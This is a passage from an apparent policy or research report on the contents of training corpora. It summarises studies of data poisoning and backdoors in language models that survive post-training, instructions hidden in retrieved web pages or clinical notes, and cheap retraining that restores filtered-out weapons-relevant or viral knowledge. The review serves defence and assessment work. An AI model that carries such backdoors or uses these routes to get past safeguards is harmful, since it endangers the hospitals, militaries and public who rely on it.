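Developers already filter web text heavily, but mostly for writing quality. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested this filtering on Poison Fountain, a real campaign to get corrupted text into training data. The quality classifier behind DCLM, a widely used open corpus, would have kept 42.6% of the campaign's text, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. The study also ran three published sets of planted text through several filtering pipelines. The planted text and its clean counterpart survived at rates that never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

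Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that the filters of another open corpus removed pages with planted text only slightly more often than unaltered pages. When they simulated planted text on ordinary web pages, the filters removed 94.5% of the altered pages and 92.8% of comparable unaltered ones. A developer who needs more text will make up the loss by collecting more pages.

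False information is harder to filter out of a pretraining corpus than accurate but dangerous knowledge, which a filter can at least find by topic. A false article about a blood thinner has the same vocabulary and tone as a true one, and removing the whole topic would also remove the accurate information that a medication checker needs.

Graf and colleagues suggest using provenance instead. A developer could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or compare a page with older copies and flag recently added text. Neither method requires the developer to know which claims are true. Records of origin, which fall under an evidence standard, can therefore help remove planted text that a content filter would let through. These methods will still miss some false claims on reputable sites, and they may give less weight to sound medical advice, since plenty of it is on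 pages that anyone can edit.

### What later training repairs

The evidence on whether post-training removes planted faults is mixed. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted four kinds of fault in 0.1% of the pretraining data, and three measurably survived post-training. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching fault they had planted, but they did not test realistic post-training.

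Hu and colleagues trained three models from scratch, with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on a web corpus in which up to 0.1% of the text was planted to make the models perform a harmful action when a prompt contained a trigger. Each model then went through three stages of clean post-training: worked examples, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The researchers counted a success if the model performed the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts at a prompt containing the trigger. After post-training, the most effective version of the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts with the smallest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 92.7% with the largest. Another type of trigger reached only 10.5% with the largest model.

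This is worrying for anyone who has to approve a model, because the poisoned models otherwise behaved normally. Without the trigger, they performed the action in at most 0.06% of samples, and the largest averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for its clean counterpart. The fault also barely showed after pretraining. It emerged once the clean worked examples had taught the model the format of its job, so someone who tested the base model before adapting it would probably have missed it.

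Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They planted a preference for one company over its competitor in several models, then put the models through clean instruction tuning. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. In the largest, planted text in 0.1% of the data raised the rate of favouring the chosen company by 19 points before tuning and 2.6 points after.

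One plausible explanation is that post-training corrects only the behavior it trains on. A preference between two companies affects ordinary answers, which instruction tuning changes directly. A backdoor responds to a trigger that clean training data may never contain, so training may leave it in place. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives this some support. In its experiments, fine-tuning planted a fault that made models comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared, and clean preference training then disabled it. Hu and colleagues drew on the same preference dataset, which is about harmless answers, but it left their fault almost unchanged (92.0% before, 91.3% after). The dataset deals directly with complying with harmful requests, and hardly at all with the commands that Hu and colleagues' models had learned to run. The two faults also entered at different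 stages of training, so the comparison cannot show whether the dataset's content or the stage explains the difference.

By this reasoning, ordinary false beliefs should be easier to fix than backdoors, yet Alber and colleagues could not remove the false beliefs in their models by instruction tuning. A model can also stop repeating a false figure but still treat the true number as larger than it is. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers trained models on social media posts that gave the number of criminal charges for deliberately starting fires as 183 instead of 24. They asked the models for the number and tested whether the models would treat it as above two thresholds, 50 and 100. As training went on, the false figure fell from 22 of 48 replies to 3, but wrong threshold decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86.

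Among the controls, models trained on neutral text got 68 of 96 decisions wrong and those trained on corrected posts got 48 wrong, so the false posts account for only part of the errors. The result still matters to hospitals, because a model that has learned a maximum dose that is far too high could stop quoting the wrong figure but still approve orders above the right one. To find out, a hospital would have to test the model's approvals as well as its recall of facts.

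For planted faults, then, premise 2 is secure and premise 3 holds in some cases. The evidence on honest mistakes is less direct. Alber and colleagues describe existing web misinformation as "incidental" poisoning, and it is reasonable to expect false text to have similar effects whatever its author intended. But their experiment does not show how many of a commercial model's errors come from such text, and the cases that Normand and colleagues collected suggest that faulty reasoning causes more of them.

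### Keeping military models separate

These findings give some experimental support to Khlaaf and colleagues, who warned in 2024 that armed forces could not rely on fine-tuning to secure a commercial model. Laboratories were already adapting such models with military data. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a backdoor survived training on clean data for a new task, and a backdoor could also survive training on military data.

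Khlaaf and colleagues extend the concern to the contractors who write and rate much of the material used in post-training, whom an adversary could recruit or impersonate. This is plausible because Souly and colleagues found that a roughly constant number of bad examples was enough in fine-tuning too. A military that replaced its pretraining corpus would therefore also have to vouch for everyone who worked on the later stages.

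Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that if military and commercial systems share a model, anyone who tampers with the commercial data or parameters also reaches the military system. They also argue that advocates of AI are replacing established safety thresholds with looser tests of general ability. In conventional safety engineering, the most demanding grade in common use allows a safety function to fail in at most one of every 10,000 cases where it is needed. A team that wanted 95% confidence of meeting that rate by testing alone would need about 30,000 cases in a row without a failure. If none of those cases contained a backdoor's trigger, the team would still not know whether the model had a backdoor. The best reason to demand provenance for a critical system is that ordinary testing can hardly detect some faults, so part of the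 assurance has to come from knowing what went into the model.

Supporters of commercial models have several replies, which Khlaaf and Myers West report and reject. The main one is that the United States is in a race with China, that rapid adoption is itself a military advantage, and that waiting for models that meet older standards would give that advantage away. Supporters also propose judging AI against average human performance, since people make mistakes in these jobs too, and they prefer trials with users to lengthy certification. The Pentagon's task force on generative AI, Task Force Lima, ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

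The argument from speed does not solve the problem of untraceable data. It assumes that delay would do more harm than the occasional compromised system, which could be true for software that summarises logistics reports but false for software that selects targets. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that unreliable systems would weaken the side that adopts them first. They also reject human performance as a benchmark because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. With a backdoor, for example, one trigger could make every copy of a model fail at once, while human analysts would be unlikely to all make the same mistake on the same day.

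Not everyone in the armed forces supports rapid adoption. Both papers quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

A defence ministry could also keep a commercial model on an isolated network, where outsiders cannot easily send it a trigger. This would help against some attacks, but the more effective trigger in Hu and colleagues' study was ordinary text that could appear in the target's own work without further action by the attacker.

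Training a commercial model further on classified records would only partly solve the problem. The records are traceable and would probably make the model better at the job, but it would still be built on the untraced corpus. The model would also become a secret to protect, because attackers can sometimes recover training data from a model's outputs alone. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that a purely military model would have the same weakness. They call for an assessment of such models that would also cover their accuracy and how well they protect intelligence.

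### What a small, traceable corpus would fix

The main benefit of a small corpus is that people can control what enters it. If Souly and colleagues are right that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a corpus of almost any size, an attacker needs about as many for a small corpus as for a large one. The small corpus is safer because it is harder to get those documents past whoever approves the sources. If a publisher later turns out to be unreliable, good records let the developer find everything that came from it and train again without it.

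Tracing a document's source takes much less work than checking its contents. A billion tokens is roughly 750 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading them once would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. A group of hospitals could pay for that, but the 80 billion tokens of patient records behind the Lang1 models would take more than 2,000 working years, and 15 trillion tokens of web text would take more than 400,000. So even when the sources of a purpose-built clinical corpus are known, usually nobody has read all of it.

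A clean corpus also doesn't protect a model from text it reads later. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note can change a model's behaviour when the model retrieves them. It considers this risk often more pressing than poisoned training data for systems that use retrieval or act as agents. A hospital that relies on package inserts to correct its medication checker therefore needs to control who can edit the inserts, whatever corpus the model was trained on.

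Trusted sources also contain errors. TechSpot notes that even PubMed contains treatments and tests that have since been replaced by better-supported ones. An article that recommended a standard dose in 1995 may come from an impeccable source and have been right when it was published. A model trained on it learns the old dose alongside the new one, and if the old advice stood for decades, the corpus may contain far more text in favour of it. A developer could use publication dates to remove or label old guidance, but not automatically, because much of it is still correct. Someone with medical knowledge would have to decide which advice is out of date, and do so again whenever the guidelines change.

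## Removing dangerous knowledge before training or suppressing it after

Accurate text can also make a corpus dangerous. A model that has learned a lot of virology could help a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to start an epidemic. A developer can filter the subject out before pretraining, or leave it in and use post-training either to make the model refuse to discuss it or to disrupt what the model has learned. For this kind of knowledge, premise 3 (that post-training does not reliably repair faults from pretraining) holds if people can easily undo the post-training methods.

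How easily people can recover knowledge suppressed after training depends on who holds the model's parameters. Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further and switch off any safeguard that runs alongside it. A company that keeps the parameters on its own servers can block suspicious requests and stop outsiders from retraining the model. Most of the research concerns open-weight models, where suppression is hardest to maintain.

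### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues began with 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. They had a language model list the key terms in these documents, then used a simple program to search the whole corpus for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms passed without further checks. This step cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents using almost no compute.

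A keyword list also catches harmless text, such as a news story about pathogens in salad, so the second stage is a small language model that the team fine-tuned as a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. It estimates the probability that a flagged document contains the unwanted material, and the filter drops the document if the estimate is above a set threshold. Because the classifier processed only flagged documents, it used about 0.83% of the computation needed to train the main model.

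The team used the classifier selectively. They trained their models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a phase called annealing, on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional material. They compared two versions of the filter that differed only in the annealing phase.

| Filter | Web text removed | Annealing text removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 8.42% of documents (keywords only) | 9.36% of documents (keywords only) |
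| Weak | 8.42% of documents (keywords only) | 4.96% of documents (keywords, then classifier) |

In the annealing text, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents the keywords had caught. The web text had no second check, so the filter probably removed a lot of harmless biology from it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the experiment, acknowledge in their survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the method discarded many benign documents.

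### Filtering compared with later suppression

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They repeated a little of the filtered models' text to reach that total. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless facts related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that presents each option to the model separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them.

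The main method compared with filtering was circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it reads dangerous text and tries to preserve its activity on ordinary text. The two methods worked about equally well against someone who could only send the model questions. Circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice score further, but filtering did better on the harder version, lowering the model's score to the level of guessing. Both had only minor effects on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

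The difference appeared when the researchers retrained each model for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the dangerous subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by post-training. Circuit breaking wore off quickly even when the researchers retrained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, without trying to defeat it. The filtered models learned no more about the dangerous subject from those articles.

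The encyclopedia result is more relevant to a hospital because staff might well fine-tune a model on the hospital's own documents, whereas nobody there is trying to extract weapons knowledge from the medication checker. If the supplier had relied on circuit breaking, staff could remove the protection without knowing it.

The resistance is modest in absolute terms. The retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be finding suitable text, and point out that the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. This argument is strongest for knowledge that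 few people have written down and weaker for anything an attacker can download in bulk from a public database.

The team also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the annealing text, reasoning that a misinformed model would be slower to learn the truth. They found no convincing benefit, and the false text often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject. They suggest it may have taught the models enough of the vocabulary to guess well.

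### Material the model reads in use

Filtering training data limits what a model learns in training, but not what someone later includes in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking worked better in this test because it also disrupted the model's use of the abstract. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

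The researchers point out that someone who can find the right abstract could read it themselves. That is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less reassuring when the model itself searches, reads dozens of papers and combines their findings, as agents now routinely do. A filtered agent with web access may be able to look up most of what it is missing, so its developer still needs safeguards that work while people are using the model.

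These experiments only partly support premise 3 for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Post-training worked about as well as filtering against people who could only ask the model questions, and better against people who supplied it with documents. Filtering was clearly better against people who could retrain the model.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or drops each document whole, but many documents mix subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured this mixing for medicine. Their document classifier labelled 18% of their web corpus as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. A document filter therefore loses a lot of useful text and lets a lot of medical text through.

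Medicine served as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because the models were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities. The aim was to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

To label individual tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Another model described each feature in words, and the researchers kept about 600 that concerned medicine. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, and repeated this until nothing changed. This could label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only its last word.

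Running this over an entire corpus would cost too much, so Rathi and Radford used it to label a sample of 8.2 million tokens, then trained a much smaller classifier on that sample. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, which helps it distinguish a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer.

They then tested two ways of keeping the labelled tokens out of training. With loss masking, the model still reads a medical token as part of the surrounding text but isn't trained to predict it. This keeps sentences intact, but the model may learn something about medicine from the context. Removal prevents this by replacing the token with a blank marker so the model never sees it, but this leaves gaps in the text.

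### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford report their main result as a compute slowdown. Suppose they train a filtered model with an amount of computation $C_f$ and then measure its loss, or prediction error, on medical papers. From a series of unfiltered models, they estimate the smaller amount of computation, $C_b$, with which an unfiltered model would have reached the same loss. The slowdown is

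$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

For the largest models tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, $S$ was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation.

These multiples are so large partly because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If loss is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, a slowdown of $S$ makes the filtered model's loss $S^{\alpha}$ times that of an unfiltered model trained with the same computation. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a value chosen only for illustration, a slowdown of 7,000 raises loss by about 56%, and a slowdown of 30 raises it by about 19%. Token removal is still much more effective, but it raises loss by far less than a factor of 7,000.

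To measure how hard the filter is to reverse, which the slowdown does not show, Rathi and Radford retrained their models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one that had gone through unlearning, which is post-training meant to erase a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens of retraining as the unlearned one. Loss masking required 3 times as many, and document filtering only 1.5 times. The advantage of document filtering was much smaller than in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who used a different subject, larger models, other post-training methods and a different test. Filtering may therefore not always give a tenfold gain in durability.

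Developers can make a filtered subject harder to restore by also training the model to be worse at it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medicine out of a corpus and, at intervals during pretraining, adjusted the model to predict medical text worse. At one billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical retraining as a model with filtering alone. The method made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text they wanted to keep, though this trade-off improved as models grew.

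### Larger models and imperfect filters

Several experiments found that filtering works better on larger models. Rathi and Radford saw the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widen as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extended the range to 5 billion and found that, relative to unfiltered models, larger filtered models learned the excluded subject less well and were harder to retrain.

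Even 5 billion parameters is small for a language model, and there is good reason to doubt that the trend continues indefinitely. In the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, larger models learned a planted fault from about the same number of documents as smaller ones, even though those documents made up a much smaller share of the corpus. A large enough model might likewise learn a dangerous subject from the few pages a filter misses. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility and call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

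In their tests with deliberately wrong labels, a slight rise in the classifier's error rate made the filter much less effective when the classifier was fairly accurate to begin with. A developer can compensate by removing everything that looks even slightly medical, but the model then gets worse at other subjects. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so a developer who decides late that a subject is too dangerous will get much less from filtering the remaining text.

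A filter can also detect dangerous text accurately in tests and still fail to make the trained model safer. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report experiments at Anthropic with text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They compared six ways of detecting such text, using example documents written by a language model. A large model given written instructions was the most accurate, narrowly ahead of a small fine-tuned one. But when the team added the large model to the small one as a second check and trained on the filtered corpus, the resulting model scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than one trained without any filter. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic examples. A regulator who accepted a classifier's accuracy as proof of a safe corpus could have approved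 the worse filter. Comparing two trained models gives better evidence but costs far more.

The small classifier alone worked better. It lowered the score on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, while scores on science, code and prose did not drop significantly. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed about a third of the model's measurable knowledge. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, scoring less than nine points above chance, so it is hard to predict how the same filter would affect a much more capable model.

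Casper and colleagues note that, in results like these, filtering seems to last when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and is less durable when it targets a niche topic or a tendency such as writing abusive text. They also cite a test on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in which filtering was ineffective. Exact comparisons are difficult because developers often do not publish how much they removed. If the pattern holds, a developer who wants filtering to last has to remove a good deal of legitimate science along with the dangerous part.

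### Models trained on genomes and proteins

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, or letters, of DNA. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, the team deliberately excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, as intended.

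The effect of the exclusion was also at least partly reversible. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that after further training on some of the excluded material, Evo 2 made better predictions about related viruses it had not seen. Maiwald and colleagues caution that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the exclusion, so there is no way to tell how much of the missing ability came back.

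To measure this, they trained protein models with and without viral data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and barely changed their performance on others. The effect grew with size. In one task, predicting how a mutation affects a protein, increasing model size improved filtered models only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the drop in performance came from a single family of viruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some other families, so a developer who looked only at the average could have believed that the filter worked for those families too.

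Retraining on the removed families restored almost all of the lost performance. The computing time for the largest model cost about $80. The cost rose steeply with model size, but an ordinary hobbyist who had the data could afford it at every size tested.

### Grading biological data by hazard

If a filter works only until someone obtains the missing data, it makes sense to control the data as well. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for this purpose. The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 1 would cover data from which a model could learn the general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Higher levels would cover data on progressively more worrying properties, up to level 4, for data on changes that could make potential pandemic viruses worse than any known natural strain.

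The controls get stricter as the data gets more sensitive, and include checks on users' identities, logs of who accessed or changed the data, and limits on how much a user can download. For the most sensitive data, approved researchers would send their code to a secure facility instead of receiving a copy. The facility would check all outputs before they left, and would not release the parameters of models trained on highly hazardous data.

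This data standard rises with the harm that misuse could cause. It grades a data set by what a model trained on it could help someone do, whatever the model is for. The proposal also fills a gap. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the levels, says that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data are risky, so some developers decide for themselves which viral data to leave out.

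Support for controls of some kind is fairly broad. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, write that after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, over 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of biological AI. But they describe their exact data levels as hypotheses, which assume that a model needs a particular kind of data to gain the matching ability. They concede that some models already make useful predictions about viruses from less sensitive data than this assumption implies. If models can generally infer what the more sensitive data would teach them, the levels would need revision.

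The proposal also concentrates on newly created data, since controls can do little about sequences that thousands of people have already downloaded. Under the proposal, governments would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible for a significant outbreak, because sharing that data quickly saves lives. Public health laboratories would then need a model with detailed knowledge of the dangerous subject.

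### When the missing subject is medicine

The medication checker has the same need every day. Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine, a subject that a model used in a hospital would need. The filtered models scored at about the level of guessing on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, but showed no noticeable loss in mathematics, physical science or the humanities.

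The filtered models' answers to patients' questions were often fluent and wrong. When asked how adults get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Another wrote that a cold occurs when the temperature falls below 40°F, and described diabetic retinopathy, a common eye disease, as a rare failure of the pancreas. These were small models, and even the unfiltered one was not a reliable source of medical advice. But a pharmacist who would probably notice the answer about bullying could easily miss a plausible one that named the wrong organ.

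A safety filter need not make a model useless in medicine. Nobody proposes removing all of medicine from commercial models, and the filters aimed at weapons were much narrower. Chen and colleagues saw no significant loss in biology and chemistry, and O'Brien and colleagues found little change in general scores. But those general scores may be a poor measure of how well a model would meet a hospital's needs. O'Brien's team left virology and medical genetics out of their general tests because both overlap heavily with the removed subject. Four other medical subjects remained among 53 topics. If every topic counted equally, a ten-point fall in all four would lower the average by less than one point.

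Wider filters are more likely to damage neighbouring subjects, and the survey by Casper and colleagues suggests that they are also the ones with lasting effects. They are likely to remove some toxicology, including the lethal doses that the checker has to know. Removing dangerous knowledge would then make the corpus worse for this use, so premise 4, that a different corpus would reduce failures without causing worse ones, would be false.

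Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could get around the conflict by giving the public a filtered model and keeping a fully capable one for trusted users. The developer could make the second by training the filtered model further on the removed text instead of starting from scratch. They expect this to be reasonably cheap for a developer but still expensive for an attacker. A hospital might even be able to add the missing knowledge itself. The 80 billion tokens of patient records used for the Lang1 models are about 260 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack, although hospital notes would not necessarily teach a model the pharmacology that a textbook would. More durable filtering methods, such as the one by Glarou and Jaggi, would make this more expensive for the hospital as well as the attacker.

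Other researchers want to keep the text in the training data. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes putting a special marker before each hazardous sentence during continued pretraining, so that the model can learn the material while developers train it to refuse harmful requests. Others store the sensitive knowledge in a separable part of the model. These approaches keep more of the useful science, but markers leave the hazardous knowledge in the model, where someone with the parameters could try to extract it.

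If developers offer two versions, the hospital should get the one with fewer exclusions. The anonymous public would then get the most strictly filtered model, while some of the most critical uses would get the one trained on the broadest corpus, which is the opposite of the content standard people usually have in mind. The hospital would also need to know which version it was buying. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had said about filtering for harmful content and found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how much.

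## Whether a model can recognise harm it was not trained on

Developers also filter out abuse, such as insults, threats and slurs, so that models will not imitate it. One objection to premise 4 is that models trained on little harmful text may be worse at dealing with it, in which case a cleaner corpus would cause some failures as well as prevent others.

The objection could concern any of three abilities: telling harmful content from harmless content, refusing a harmful request, or explaining why something is harmful. A model can have one without the others. For instance, it could refuse every question that names a drug without knowing which drugs are dangerous. A medication checker rarely needs to refuse requests, but it must recognise a tenfold overdose and explain to the pharmacist why it is dangerous. Most experiments measure recognition or refusal, and very few measure explanation.

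### Filtering abuse out of web text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4, a public corpus of web pages. They scored each document with Perspective API, which estimates how likely people are to find a text insulting, threatening or profane. They then removed documents above a chosen score. For comparison, they trained another model without the least toxic documents.

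They measured how often each model produced toxic text and how well it identified toxic text in four tests. Before the identification tests, they fine-tuned every model on examples of the task, so any remaining differences should come from pretraining. The changes below are averages relative to the unfiltered model.

| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Identifying toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
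| Least toxic | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Toxicity score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Toxicity score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Toxicity score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

Filtering reduced toxic output far more than it reduced the model's ability to identify toxicity. The smaller changes in identification may be noise, because the paper gives two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 that differ by up to 1.9 points on the same test. The loss under the strictest filter is less likely to be noise. It came mostly from DynaHate, a collection of examples meant to be hard for classifiers, where the score in the last round fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, another test of hateful language, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The heavily filtered model could still identify most abuse but did much worse on the difficult examples.

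The strictest filter also removed 39% of the text, and the smaller corpus might explain part of the loss. It probably does not explain all of it, since a separate filter for writing quality removed 54% of C4 and slightly improved identification. The figures for toxic output have a different weakness, because the study used Perspective API both to select documents for removal and to score much of the models' output. The filtered models had therefore learned from text that the same tool had already scored as less toxic.

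Longpre and colleagues concluded that no single filter suits every use, and they advised developers of toxicity detectors to remove the least toxic text rather than the most toxic. They measured toxic output in base models, but almost everyone now uses models that have also gone through post-training, so the results are dated in that respect.

### Adding abuse to make a model easier to control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, included the later stages. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on clean text from C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan posts made up 0 to 25% of the corpus, in steps of five points. Every copy got the same amount of C4, so a loss of ordinary text could not explain the results.

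They expected the forum posts to help because of how a neural network stores concepts. A model represents many concepts, or features, as directions in the space of its internal activity. It has more features than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 in the feature's direction. A value of 0 means that the feature is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, even the best arrangement leaves an average entanglement of at least

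$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

In a toy model with 12 features in 4 dimensions, the minimum entanglement is 0.43. When one group of features was rare in the training data, those features were more entangled than the rest. Adding examples of them reduced their entanglement towards the average of about 0.8.

If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on little abusive text will represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen direction while it generates text, so using it against toxicity would also disturb those other concepts.

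The team tested whether forum posts gave the language model a clearer concept of toxicity by training probes, simple classifiers that each use the activity of one small component of the model to predict whether a text is toxic. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% forum text than in the one trained on none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). But the model trained on forum text had more components whose probes were especially accurate, which matters because steering acts on only the 30 components with the most accurate probes.

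They then steered the models at three strengths and scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. The last column gives the loss, or prediction error, on ordinary web text.

| Corpus | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
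| C4 only | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% forum text | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% forum text | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% forum text | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% forum text | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on forum posts was more toxic than the clean one. With steering, it was less toxic at every strength, and a 10% share of forum posts gave the lowest scores. The score of 2.63 came from strong steering, which raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23 and perplexity by about 84%, so it is fairer to compare models with similar losses. Weak steering of the forum-trained model gave lower toxicity on both sets of prompts, and a lower loss, than medium steering of the clean model. At a loss of about 2.85, the forum-trained model was much less toxic on ToxiGen and slightly more toxic on the other set.

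More common kinds of post-training showed the same pattern less strongly. After fine-tuning on worked examples, the ToxiGen score was 39.27 for the clean model and 37.62 for the one with 10% forum text. After training on people's preferences between answers, the scores were 38.86 and 27.45. Both methods gave their lowest ToxiGen score at 15% forum text, so 10% is not always the best share. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right share by experiment.

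The benefit also lasts only as long as the post-training does. If someone switched off the steering in an open-weight model, the one trained on toxic data would be more toxic than the clean one. The team attacked both models with 200 prompts optimised to extract harmful answers. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 92 times against the clean model and 77 times against the model trained on toxic data, a difference that could be due to chance.

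### Rewriting or labelling harmful text

A developer can teach a model about harm without training it on raw abuse. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and used a language model to make the harmful ones more instructive. It rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3, adding context and warnings, and turned those that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. It then turned those dialogues into articles about the ethics involved.

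The team pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures, then trained all of them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. At that point every model refused nearly all such requests. Differences appeared after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. The model pretrained on raw web text then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model pretrained only on documents with a score of 0 complied with 43.8%. The figure fell to 33.6% when the team added the rewritten documents, to 25.1% when it added the refusals and to 20.0% when it added the ethics articles.

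The researchers attribute the poor result with the safest documents to the model's lack of experience with harmful patterns. That is plausible, but the difference is only five points, and restricting the corpus to those documents also removes a lot of harmless text. The later improvements are larger and suggest that a model can learn to handle harm from descriptions of it, but they do not show that it needs examples of the abuse itself.

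Labels produced the largest further improvement. The team inserted a warning marker at random points in harmful passages, so the model learned to associate the two. When the finished model writes, a search procedure considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. Compliance after the mathematics training fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the team introduced the marker only during fine-tuning. This supports premise 3 for one kind of behaviour, since the same label worked much better when the model learned it early.

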